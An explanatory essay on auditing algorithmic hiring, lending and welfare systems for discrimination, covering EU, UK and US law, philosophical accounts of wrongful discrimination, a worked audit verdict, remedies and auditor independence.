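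The police said that the manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons, and that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. Auditors often hear both answers. The court understood the manufacturer's position but held that the police still had to meet their own duty, which they could not delegate. It also noted that human reviewers can make mistakes, particularly when identifying people. A British council that buys a screening tool therefore can't rely on the vendor's assurances, although a private employer has no equivalent general duty.

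### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act will require private companies to look for bias too, though the duty falls mainly on developers. The Act classes recruitment tools and tools that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must examine training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Article 9 requires them to manage risks throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires them to monitor how it performs after they sell it. He and colleagues treat checks for discriminatory output as part of that monitoring, but note that the Act does not yet specify how to design the monitoring.

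Organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it according to the developer's instructions. If they control the input data, they must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for recruitment, public benefits and the other listed uses, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Discrimination law did not change, so the employer in Amsterdam can already face a claim over its 0.76 ratio, and complying with the AI Act will not by itself defeat that claim.

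Holstege and colleagues list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit profiling like DUO's, but the Act may not have applied to DUO's profile, which was a points table that officials had drawn up by hand. The Act defines AI by its capacity to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

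## When a lawful bias is still wrong

The Dutch student finance agency used an unjustified criterion that counted against both students with a migration background and vocational students of Dutch origin. Only the students with a migration background had a discrimination claim, but most people would still say that the agency had treated the vocational students of Dutch origin badly.

To explain why a lawful bias can still be wrong, we need to know what makes discrimination wrong, and statutes can't settle that. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, warns against inferring moral wrongness from discrimination law, or inferring that the law does or should forbid something because it is morally wrong. Many philosophers define discrimination neutrally, as disadvantaging people because of some trait, and then ask which cases are wrong. By "wrong" they often mean only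 that there is a moral reason against the act, which stronger reasons may outweigh.

### Four accounts of the wrong

Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong for a manager to dismiss a woman because he dislikes women. Philosophers disagree about why it is wrong, and their disagreement matters more when software makes the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* sets out the main explanations.

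Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. He gives harm more weight when it falls on people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, and many small acts of discrimination can add up to a large disadvantage for a group. This harm doesn't require intent, so software can cause it as easily as a manager can. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, argues that harm, rather than unequal fairness metrics, also explains what is bad about indirect discrimination by algorithms. An organisation can equalise a metric by treating one group worse without treating anyone better. The same error can also hurt one group more than another, as when a needless fraud investigation delays payments to families with no savings.

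The main objection to the harm account is that some discrimination seems wrong even though it harms nobody. Suppose the manager convincingly blames the dismissed woman's performance, nobody ever learns his real reason, and she soon finds a better-paid job. A defender of the account can say that the manager is a bad man but his act wasn't wrong, or that we need a rule against all such dismissals because most of them do harm. Neither answer explains why the woman herself seems to have grounds for complaint.

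Benjamin Eidelson's account does explain it. Respecting people as equals means giving their interests the same weight as anyone else's. The manager took the woman's sex as a reason to count her interests for less, which was disrespectful even though she ended up better off. The usual objection is that a person's reasons don't affect whether an act is permissible. Someone who saves a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward has still done nothing wrong. *No Disrespect* argues along these lines that the intuitions behind Eidelson's account may only reflect our low opinion of the discriminator's character. Eidelson's defenders reply that discrimination is an exception, because employers may dismiss people for many reasons and sometimes only the reason makes a dismissal wrong.

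Software does not weigh anybody's interests, so on this account the wrong has to lie with people. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) accepts that theories about a decision-maker's state of mind do not apply naturally to algorithms. But developers may deserve blame for deliberately building in a bias or negligently overlooking one, and an institution may be responsible for a judgement its members reached together. The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that negligence is itself disrespectful, because failing to consider whom a rule will hurt gives too little weight to those people's interests. Her description fits the Dutch agency, which never checked its profile for bias.

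Deborah Hellman argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, meaning that it marks them as having lower moral worth and comes from someone with power over them. History and social convention determine what a practice expresses, which is why dismissing people for being women demeans them but dismissing people for having two-syllable surnames, though strange, does not. *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, by Reinhardt, applies this account to algorithms and stresses that a practice can demean people whether or not they perceive it that way. It can also demean them without anyone intending it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites a finding by Sweeney that online searches for Black-sounding first names were 25 per cent more likely to return a result related to an arrest record.

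Critics doubt that social meaning matters in itself. A tourist who uses a slur without understanding it, and hurts nobody, hardly seems to have done wrong. If the slur is wrong only when it causes harm or comes from a bad attitude, Hellman's account reduces to one of the other two. Software raises a further problem, because when a model with hundreds of inputs deducts a few points for one of them, the deduction may express nothing to anyone. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, responds by adding social meaning and stigma to Eidelson's theory. On this modified theory, secret discrimination by an algorithm is morally neutral in limited cases. Sahlgren finds the conclusion striking but defensible, since secrecy also damages trust and accountability. The result is still awkward, because people rarely find out why a model scored them as it did.

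Moreau thinks discrimination is wrong when it fails to treat people as equals, which can happen in three ways. Software can contribute to all of them. Discrimination can keep a group subordinate, with less power and credibility than others and more censure. It can take away what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide where to work or how to present oneself without always having to treat a trait as a disadvantage. A 55-year-old who removes every date from her CV because she expects software to mark her down has lost some of this freedom. Discrimination can also deny people a basic good, something they need to be, and be seen as, full members of society.

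These may not be separate wrongs. A trait usually becomes a constant burden only where the people who have it are already subordinate, and a good is "basic" only if people lose standing without it. If these wrongs are all forms of subordination, Moreau still has to explain why subordination is wrong, and the obvious answers are harm and disrespect.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, concludes that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some clear cases of direct discrimination, but explain indirect and algorithmic discrimination less well. He calls the prospects for a single account "bleak". This matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher, because an auditor can use each account to identify different facts to check: who lost what, whether anyone considered the people affected, what the practice expresses, and how it affects their position in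 society.

### Who answers for the software

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) traces discrimination in an algorithm to three human choices: the outcome it predicts, the inputs it may consider, and the procedure for training it. A mathematical appendix attributes all of the discrimination to those choices. An auditor can start with them, since somebody made each choice and may have written down why. But finding the choice does not establish blame, as Stinson also insists. Sahlgren points out that many people contribute to such a system, and that a model can disadvantage a group even without biased design choices, because it learns from an unequal society.

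In *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?*, Cossette-Lefebvre attributes the wrong of indirect discrimination to structural disadvantage and negligence, so a person can be at fault without wanting to hurt anyone. On this view, a developer who could not have foreseen a disparity is less to blame than a manager who received figures showing it and kept the system running.

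Public reaction is a poor guide to responsibility. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants blamed a system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but did not blame the system more. The paper also cites earlier work in which people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. An organisation may therefore receive fewer complaints after it automates a biased decision, even if the bias is the same.

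### Motives, inputs and effects

Thomsen uses algorithms to question the line between direct and indirect discrimination. In his example, four employers have hiring software that disadvantages women. Some of them want to avoid hiring women and some do not. Some of the software uses sex as an input, and the rest uses features such as height that predict performance only because they correlate with sex. Whether each tool discriminates directly depends on whether we go by the employer's motive or the tool's inputs:

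| | The employer wants to avoid hiring women | The employer has no such aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex is an input** | Direct by either test | Indirect by motive, direct by inputs |
| **The inputs only correlate with sex** | Direct by motive, indirect by inputs | Indirect by either test |

Thomsen finds it strange to classify two identical tools differently because of what their owners were thinking, so he classifies tools by their inputs. The owner's decision is a separate act. An employer who chooses height in order to keep women out discriminates directly by making that choice, but the resulting tool discriminates indirectly. Separating the two is useful in an audit because they need different evidence. Auditors can classify the tool from its inputs, but they need emails and interviews to establish the employer's motive. The separation does not excuse the employer, whose motive still counts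 in law.

Very close proxies make the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination even harder to draw. If every woman were shorter than every man, a height rule would have the same effect as a ban on women without mentioning sex. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, propose a third category, "non-direct" discrimination, for important kinds of algorithmic discrimination.

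The law treats direct discrimination as the more serious wrong, but Thomsen doubts that it is always morally worse. He imagines a model that discriminates directly, in which an applicant's sex is worth 2 points and another input is worth up to 100, so sex almost never changes the result. In a second model, which discriminates indirectly, sex is not an input, but a feature that correlates with it is worth up to 5,000 points and nearly always determines the result. He concedes that a model trained for accuracy would not normally give a proxy more weight than sex itself. Even so, an auditor cannot work out from a list of inputs how much anyone lost.

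### Discriminating between groups and against one

A gym with separate but equally good changing rooms for men and women discriminates between the sexes. If the women's room is worse, the gym also discriminates against women. Thomsen argues that algorithms often discriminate between groups without discriminating against any of them. Suppose a diagnostic model uses sex and ethnicity because the risk of a disease varies with both, and doctors treat everyone it identifies as ill. The model distinguishes between groups, and every group is better off. Now suppose a state uses the same diagnoses to kill women and minorities who are ill. The model's predictions have not changed, so Thomsen attributes the discrimination against those groups to how the state uses the predictions.

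The same applies to reoffending scores, so an auditor has to examine what happens to people after they are scored. But Thomsen's argument works best for accurate predictions that someone else acts on. If a model underrates one group, its errors are part of the problem however it is used. And at the call centre, nobody looks at the applicants the tool doesn't forward, so there is no later human decision to blame. A vendor that sells software to reject people can't plausibly claim that it only supplies information.

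### Compared with what?

Thomsen argues that when a system discriminates in a morally bad way, this is not necessarily a reason to stop using it, because the alternative may be worse. He imagines a court that uses a somewhat discriminatory tool to predict reoffending. Without the tool, the judges would make the predictions themselves. Many of them have strong implicit biases and a few are secretly racist, so abandoning the tool would increase the discrimination.

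Thomsen compares a system with the alternatives that are actually available. Using the system is bad, as far as discrimination goes, if it discriminates more badly than at least one of them. It isn't enough for software to be better than people, since a fairer program may be available at the same price. We also shouldn't compare it only with the fairest program that anyone could train, because training might take years and the court would have to use something in the meantime.

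When Amsterdam abandoned its welfare fraud model, it went back to caseworkers who had shown similar biases. By Thomsen's standard, the model's bias was a reason to stop only if the caseworkers were less biased or the city had some third option, although the model's poor results were a good reason in themselves. Having a person check a system's output does not always reduce bias either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness cites a study by Albright in which judges were more likely to override a risk tool's advice and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

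The comparison should also account for systemic rejection, since a prejudiced recruiter affects only one employer's applicants. There may also be reasons unrelated to bias for wanting a human decision-maker. The same entry describes Eggert's argument that moral duties do not constrain machines, and that machines cannot appreciate the moral side of what they do. Someone who accepts this could prefer a slightly more biased human judge, but would have to explain to the people harmed by the extra bias why it was worth it.

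### Four hard cases

A lender's model does not use applicants' race, but it gives Black applicants lower scores on average because they have less income and wealth on average. Suppose its risk estimates are accurate and a court accepts the lender's justification. On the disrespect account, it is hard to show that the lender did anything wrong, because it may have given everyone's interests equal weight. Eidelson responds that decision-makers may generalise about groups if they also pay attention to how a person's own choices set that person apart. But borrowers can find it hard to show that they are different, because poor people who would repay often lack the features that would prove it.

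If past wrongs made the applicants poorer, Hellman would object that the refusal compounds an injustice. She counts that as a moral reason against it, though not always a decisive one. Eidelson is more concerned with the future, and thinks lenders should care whether their scores keep race and poverty linked. Hellman's reason does not apply to the call centre's diploma requirement, because introducing a new diploma was no injustice to older people. Eidelson's might, if losing such jobs adds to a lasting disadvantage for them.

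Neither view holds that predictive accuracy is enough to justify using a trait. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* observes that data mining can make any trait seem relevant, even a liking for green. If accuracy were enough, there would be no limit on which groups an organisation could disadvantage. Fairness sometimes requires ignoring real differences, as when airport staff scan everyone's bags although some passengers pose more risk than others.

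A lawful bias can still be wrong when it harms a disadvantaged group that no law protects. Poor people are the clearest example. On the harm account, a loss to someone who is already badly off counts heavily, whether or not a statute covers them. Groups that an algorithm creates are a harder case. Suppose several people named Jamila defaulted in a lender's training data by coincidence, and the model now rejects everyone with that name. If the name has no connection with race in the data, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman see no moral problem when only one lender does this. But they do see a problem if every lender relies on the same data, because people named Jamila then can't borrow at all.

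*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* expresses doubt that such groups fit existing theories of discrimination, which mostly look for real and lasting disadvantage in several areas of life. Membership of a machine-made group may be brief and affect only one decision. But it can last long enough to matter, as it did for people whose poor pymetrics results carried over from one employer to the next. On Moreau's account, people the tool rejected everywhere could complain that it had denied them access to a basic good.

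Public bodies have a well-established duty not to act arbitrarily, and the agency had never properly tested its criterion. Dutch vocational students may therefore not need a theory of discrimination to object to it.

Suppose a company announces that it prefers men for senior posts, in a country where this is legal, and buys software that ranks men higher. The software faithfully carries out the company's stated values, but the practice is still wrong under all four accounts because it denies women jobs, discounts their interests, demeans them in public and helps keep them subordinate.

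The company's openness saves women from wasting their time applying and shows critics what to attack. But the announcement also spreads the insult and forces women to plan their careers around it. A rival that used the same software while promising equal chances would be less honest but perhaps less demeaning.

Thomsen describes an employer who wants to avoid hiring women and therefore favours applicants who went to certain schools and have certain hobbies. His ideas about what men and women do are badly out of date, so the policy does not disadvantage women. On the harm account, nothing bad has happened yet, but on the disrespect account he has already wronged the women who applied by trying to exclude them.

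If the employer had put his aim in writing, an auditor would have to report that the system departs from it. But the auditor must not recommend correcting the system, because that would create the discrimination the employer failed to achieve. The auditor should also warn that the result is fair only by accident and could become unfair as soon as someone updates the list of schools.

### What consistency with stated values proves

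An audit against stated values tests only whether the system matches the statement, so a system that carries out a vile value passes as easily as one that carries out an admirable value. A match is evidence that the organisation described its system honestly and that the system does what its owner intended. This is useful, because applicants can rely on an honest description and an organisation that controls its system can repair it, but it is not evidence that the values are acceptable.

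An agreed public standard is still a better basis for an audit than the auditor's own morality. Philosophers have not settled what makes a bias wrong, so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same lender. An organisation can't prepare for a standard that it learns about only when the auditor reports, and the people its decisions affect did not choose the auditor and cannot remove one. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* cites a proposal by Reuben Binns to hold both public and private algorithmic decisions to "public reason", which roughly means justifying them on grounds that people with different moral views could accept.

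This is a good argument against letting auditors fail a system on private moral grounds, but it gives little support for using an organisation's own values as the standard. The call centre's employer wrote its careers page without anyone else's agreement. Discrimination law, human rights conventions and codes drawn up with the people affected have a better claim to be public standards.

Public standards can also be unjust, especially when the people they hurt had no say in them. The literacy tests that American states once required of voters did not mention race, but the officials behind them meant to keep Black citizens from voting. Without the vote, those citizens had less power to change the rule. An auditor who could apply only the official standard would have had to approve the tests if officials gave them as written.

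The auditor can instead use the public standard for the formal verdict and report moral objections separately, with the facts behind them. For example, the auditor might report that older applicants lose half their chance of an interview and that nobody has checked whether the job needs the diploma. Readers can use this information whichever account of discrimination they accept. When all four accounts condemn a practice, as they do with the company that prefers men, the objection does not depend on the auditor's personal morality.

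## Reaching a verdict and answering for false claims

An audit of the call centre's tool produces several numbers, some good for the employer and some bad. The written finding has to show how the auditor got from those numbers to a verdict, so that a reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute. It begins with the claim exactly as the employer published it, followed by the norm, the exceptions and who chose them, the metric, and the result with its margin of error. The auditor's conclusions about consistency, law and ethics come last, and each needs its own entry because a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

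### A specimen verdict

Suppose the employer agreed to two norms before testing began, one about age groups and one about individual applications. Suppose also that all 400 CVs in the paired test met the job's requirements, and that the tool always gave identical CVs the same answer. The finding might then look like this, with 95 per cent confidence intervals as the ranges:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
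|---|---|
| Claim | "An equal chance for every qualified applicant" (employer's careers page, copied on the first day of the audit) |
| Norm 1 | Among qualified applicants, the share of people aged 40 or older whom the tool forwards is at least 0.8 of the share of younger people |
| Norm 2 | Changing only the date of birth does not lower an older qualified applicant's chance |
| Meaning of "qualified" | Holds the diploma. The employer chose this definition and has not tested it against job performance |
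| Exceptions | Accepted: the tool may prefer qualified applicants with more customer service experience (head of recruitment, citing performance records). Refused: a preference for recent graduates, for which the employer gave no evidence |
| Metrics | Ratio of true positive rates for norm 1, paired test for norm 2 |
| Result for norm 1 | The tool forwarded 60 of 100 older and 180 of 300 younger qualified applicants: ratio 1.00 (range 0.83 to 1.20) |
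| Result for norm 2 | Of 400 pairs, the tool forwarded only the younger version in 24 and only the older in 6: a loss of 4.5 percentage points for older applicants (range 1.9 to 7.1) |
| Also measured | Among all applicants, the tool forwarded 15 per cent of older and 30 per cent of younger people: ratio 0.50 (range 0.38 to 0.65) |
| Consistency | Norm 1 kept, norm 2 broken. The employer did not keep its promise to every qualified applicant |
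| Law (the auditor's view of the risk, not a ruling) | In Great Britain, the result for norm 2 is good evidence of direct age discrimination, which the employer would have to justify. It would also have to justify the diploma. In the United States, a court would ask whose intent the result for norm 2 reflects, and applicants may be unable to challenge the diploma |
| Ethics | Older applicants have half the chance of reaching a recruiter, and nobody has checked whether the job needs the diploma. The tool also marks people down for their age itself |

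The two norms can lead to different verdicts because the older qualified applicants may have had stronger CVs than the younger ones. Their extra experience would then have offset the deduction, which would not show in the equal rates of 60 per cent. An employer that had agreed only to norm 1 would have passed the audit.

The tool passes norm 1 partly because enough older people were qualified. If there had been only 20 and the tool had forwarded 12 of them, the rate would still be 60 per cent, but the range for the ratio would run from 0.69 to 1.45. The auditor should then record "inconclusive", because the tool could have either met or breached the norm. When the tool does pass, "We found no breach of norm 1 in the version in use in March" is much harder for a marketing department to exaggerate than "fair".

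### What to do after a failed test

The employer can change the model, the cut-off score, how it uses the tool or the statement on its careers page, or it can withdraw the tool.

Changing the model is the best choice when the employer knows which input is at fault. Here it could start by removing the date of birth and anything that reveals it, such as the year an applicant left school. Replacing the diploma with a skills test would do more, because it would admit older people who can do the job without the diploma. But retraining the model may worsen results that were acceptable before.

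Setting a new cut-off is quicker. If the tool forwarded all 400 qualified applicants instead of 240, no qualified person would lose a place because of age, and recruiters would have 160 more applications to read. The tool would forward 50 per cent of younger applicants and 25 per cent of older ones, so the ratio among all applicants would still be 0.5. A lower cut-off for older people alone could narrow that gap, but only by treating applicants differently because of their age.

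Alternatively, the employer could keep the tool but stop it from rejecting anyone. The tool would put 240 applications at the top of the pile and a recruiter would read the other 760, which would take about 25 hours at two minutes each. This suits an employer that trusts the tool to spot good applicants but not to rule people out. It fails if the recruiter simply follows the tool's order.

Withdrawing a tool is the right choice when the harm is serious and nobody can find the cause soon. The employer still has to check what will replace the tool, because its recruiters may be more biased than the software. A temporary withdrawal is often easier to defend than keeping a tool that failed or abandoning it for good.

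The employer could easily replace its promise with "We welcome applicants of all ages", and no test of the tool could then contradict the careers page. Yet the tool would still reject only the older version of a CV four times as often as it rejected only the younger one. An employer can restore consistency by changing either the statement or the system, but only changing the system can reduce the harm to applicants.

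While the repair is under way, the employer could publish a more candid statement, such as "We consider only applicants who hold the diploma." This would save people without the diploma the trouble of applying. It can't help those who have already relied on the old promise, but the employer could reopen their rejected applications, starting with those of the 40 qualified older people whom the tool did not forward.

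### When the claim itself breaks the law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" acts or practices (UDAP). *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) sets out the test for deception: a practice misleads consumers or is likely to, their interpretation is reasonable, and the claim is material, which roughly means it could affect their choices. The test does not require that any protected group be disadvantaged, so a false fairness claim can be unlawful even if the system discriminates against nobody.

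The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this law to IntelliVision, a California company whose facial recognition software is used in home security systems. The company had advertised that its software had zero gender or racial bias and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the complaint, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that tests by the US standards institute NIST undermined the company's claims.

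IntelliVision settled, and the order forbids it to misrepresent how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It may not call the software accurate or unbiased unless it has competent and reliable tests to support the claim. All five commissioners voted for the settlement, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency. The order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Each breach can cost the company up to $51,744.

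Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the software was biased. The FTC did not need to prove that it was, since its complaint was that the company had no support for its claim. Advertising "zero bias" is particularly rash because every test has a margin of error, so no test can show that a gap is exactly zero.

The remedy is also narrow. The terms the FTC announced do not require IntelliVision to make its software work equally well for everyone, so the company can comply by deleting the claim. The FTC went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it accused of failing to prevent facial recognition in its shops from harming customers. That settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years, which changed how the chain treated its customers.

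It is less clear whether the call centre's promise falls under this law, because job applicants are not buying anything. A vendor's advertisement to employers is closer to the usual case. Every state has a similar statute. Gillis and colleagues note that these statutes generally allow consumers to sue, although seven states exempt most lenders.

### One set of models under two laws

Section 5 also forbids *unfair* practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under President Biden, US regulators argued that this definition could cover discrimination. Gillis and colleagues tested how the unfairness rule would differ from disparate impact if regulators applied both to the same lending models.

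The researchers trained a wide range of models on each of three public datasets to predict income, creditworthiness or whether a Boston mortgage application succeeded. They kept only the more accurate models, between 250 and 464 per dataset, and measured each one's accuracy and the gap in approval rates between two groups. They then picked a baseline model for each dataset and asked which of the others a lender should accept as a replacement.

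Neither law sets a numerical threshold, so the researchers tried several. For disparate impact, they accepted a less discriminatory replacement if its loss of accuracy stayed within a fixed limit, and they tried limits of up to 2 per cent. Some lenders use a limit of one or two percentage points. For unfairness, they weighed costs against benefits, requiring the gap to shrink by between one and four points for each point of accuracy lost.

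| Replacement model | Disparate impact | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Income data: the gap shrinks by 0.75 points and accuracy falls by less than 1 | Acceptable under the lenient limits | Unacceptable at every rate |
| German credit data: model C | Unacceptable under every limit | Acceptable at every rate |
| Boston mortgages: model A, more accurate and with a smaller gap | Acceptable | Acceptable |
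| Boston mortgages: model C | Unacceptable | Acceptable at two of the rates |

The disparate-impact rule limits how much accuracy a model can lose, no matter how much it narrows the gap. The unfairness rule allows a large loss of accuracy if the gap shrinks enough. Some models for the German data almost eliminated the gap but were 4.5 per cent less accurate, which exceeded all of the disparate-impact limits.

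If a lender switched to a model with the same figures as the alternative version of the two-group tool, which has an impact ratio of 0.90, accuracy would fall from 80 to about 78.5 per cent and the gap in approval rates would shrink from 12 to about 4.6 points. The gap would shrink by nearly five points for each point of accuracy lost, which would satisfy the strictest unfairness rule. Under disparate impact, the model would pass a two-point limit on lost accuracy but fail a one-point limit.

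The two laws may also differ on how large a gap must be for them to apply. The baseline model for the German data had a gap between 10 and 15 points. If disparate impact applied from 10 points and "substantial injury" began at 15, only disparate impact would apply to the model. Gillis and colleagues chose these thresholds as illustrations, and they think a very small gap that badly hurts a few people could count as substantial injury but not disparate impact.

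The German data don't reliably record sex, so the figures comparing male and female borrowers aren't evidence about real lending to women. This doesn't affect the comparison of the two rules, which would work the same way with invented groups.

### The FTC's retreat from disparate impact

In October 2022 the FTC accused the car dealer Passport of "unfair discrimination" against Black and Latino customers, the first time a majority of its commissioners had backed that theory. In August 2026 the agency voted 2–0 to abandon it. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* rules out disparate-impact claims under any law and discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. When it announced the policy, the FTC said it would still pursue lenders for disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The agency also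 agreed to stop monitoring and enforcing compliance duties in three earlier settlements with car dealers, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The FTC argues that Section 5 can't be a discrimination law because it does not mention discrimination, list protected groups or provide the usual defences. This argument is less conclusive than it sounds, because the law names few of the practices it covers, and an injury that people can't avoid is still an injury when it falls mainly on one race. But the only court to consider a similar theory that discrimination can be an unfair practice, in a 2023 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, rejected it.

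A better argument is that the earlier commissioners misapplied the theory. They treated the difference in prices as the unfair practice, when they should have identified the policy that caused it. A company can show that a pricing policy has benefits, which is hardly possible for a racial gap. Gillis and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing one model with a specific replacement.

The agency's attack on statistics is much weaker. It lists Fisher's exact test among "suspect methodologies", although the test only calculates how often chance would produce a given gap.

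Critics also dispute the FTC's account of lending law. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does authorise disparate-impact claims, and the FTC concedes that some courts have agreed. The new policy does not bind courts or override state law. It also does not protect a vendor that falsely advertises its software as free of bias, because the claim against that vendor would be for deception.

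### Can correcting a bias deceive people?

A month before this retreat, the FTC (2026) proposed a new use for the law on deception, saying that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their AI systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how federal law applies to states that require changes to "truthful outputs".

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told people, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal makes that claim false. Under the proposed statement, honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits are not deceptive. Obeying a state law is no defence, and federal law overrides a state law that requires such deception. The FTC's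 main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it says could push developers to alter outputs to avoid a disparate impact. Companies can protect themselves by disclosing their aims, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It objects that the agency cites no case in which obeying a state AI law deceived anyone. Colorado had already repealed much of its law, and the rest was not yet in force. The committee also argues that bias is a form of inaccuracy. It says that under the FTC's theory, a company might be deceiving people if it fixed a tenant-screening system that accepted white applicants and rejected similar Black ones.

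In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) thinks people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if the AI pursues aims they would not expect, but he also thinks parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's established approach.

Whether correcting a tool makes it less accurate depends on what was wrong with the tool. If supervisors underrated group B in the two-group example, selecting more people from that group could bring the tool's decisions closer to the truth, even though they would match the supervisors' records less well. If the records were right, the version with the 0.90 ratio would be less accurate, and a vendor that sold it as the most accurate version would be misleading its customers, whatever its motive.

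That much follows from ordinary deception law, but the argument about state law does not, because a vendor could correct the bias and tell its customers. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency could argue instead that such laws obstruct the Act's purpose by pressing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has tested that theory. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August.

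An employer or vendor that corrects a bias should therefore check its claims about accuracy as well as fairness. Together, the FTC's positions also create a poor incentive, because a vendor that makes no claims about bias and never corrects it gives the agency little reason to object.

### Who pays the auditor, and who sets the scope

How well an order requiring "competent and reliable" testing works depends on the tester. Most auditors work for the organisation they audit, which can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the result. For example, pymetrics paid for the audit it passed, and the contract left out the yearly checks on real applicants. Readers have reason to ask what a paying client could control, although payment does not make a finding false.

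Some safeguards are cheap. The client can pay in full before it sees any results, and the contract can let the auditor publish them whether or not they favor the client. The auditor can disclose the fee, any other work for the client, and every test the client refused. Having a regulator or an industry fund choose and pay the auditor would be safer still, but somebody would have to finance that, and an auditor who doesn't know the tool would need longer to understand it.

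An auditor's independence does little good if the client picks what to test. Suppose an employer uses its tool for 20 jobs, two of which have a serious bias, and lets the auditor examine five. An auditor who picks the five at random has a 55 per cent chance of missing both biased jobs. An employer that knows which jobs are biased can choose five others. The report should therefore state how many jobs, groups and versions existed, how many the auditor tested, and who chose them.

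A client can also commission several audits and publish only a favourable one. If a borderline tool has an even chance of passing any one audit, an employer that commissions five independent audits has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. Registering each audit publicly before it starts would expose this practice.

A verdict applies only to the version the auditor tested. The employer should commission a new test when the vendor retrains the model, someone changes the cut-off or the instructions to a language model, or a different kind of applicant starts to apply. The auditor should then repeat every test, not just the one that failed, because an attempt to correct one bias can widen other gaps, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare model.

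The new test also needs fresh CVs, because a developer may have adjusted the tool until it handled the old ones correctly. There must be enough of them to show whether the repair worked. Before the repair, the call centre's tool changed its answer in 30 of 400 pairs. With only 40 pairs, it would probably have changed about three answers, so an auditor who found no significant difference after the repair would learn almost nothing about whether it worked.
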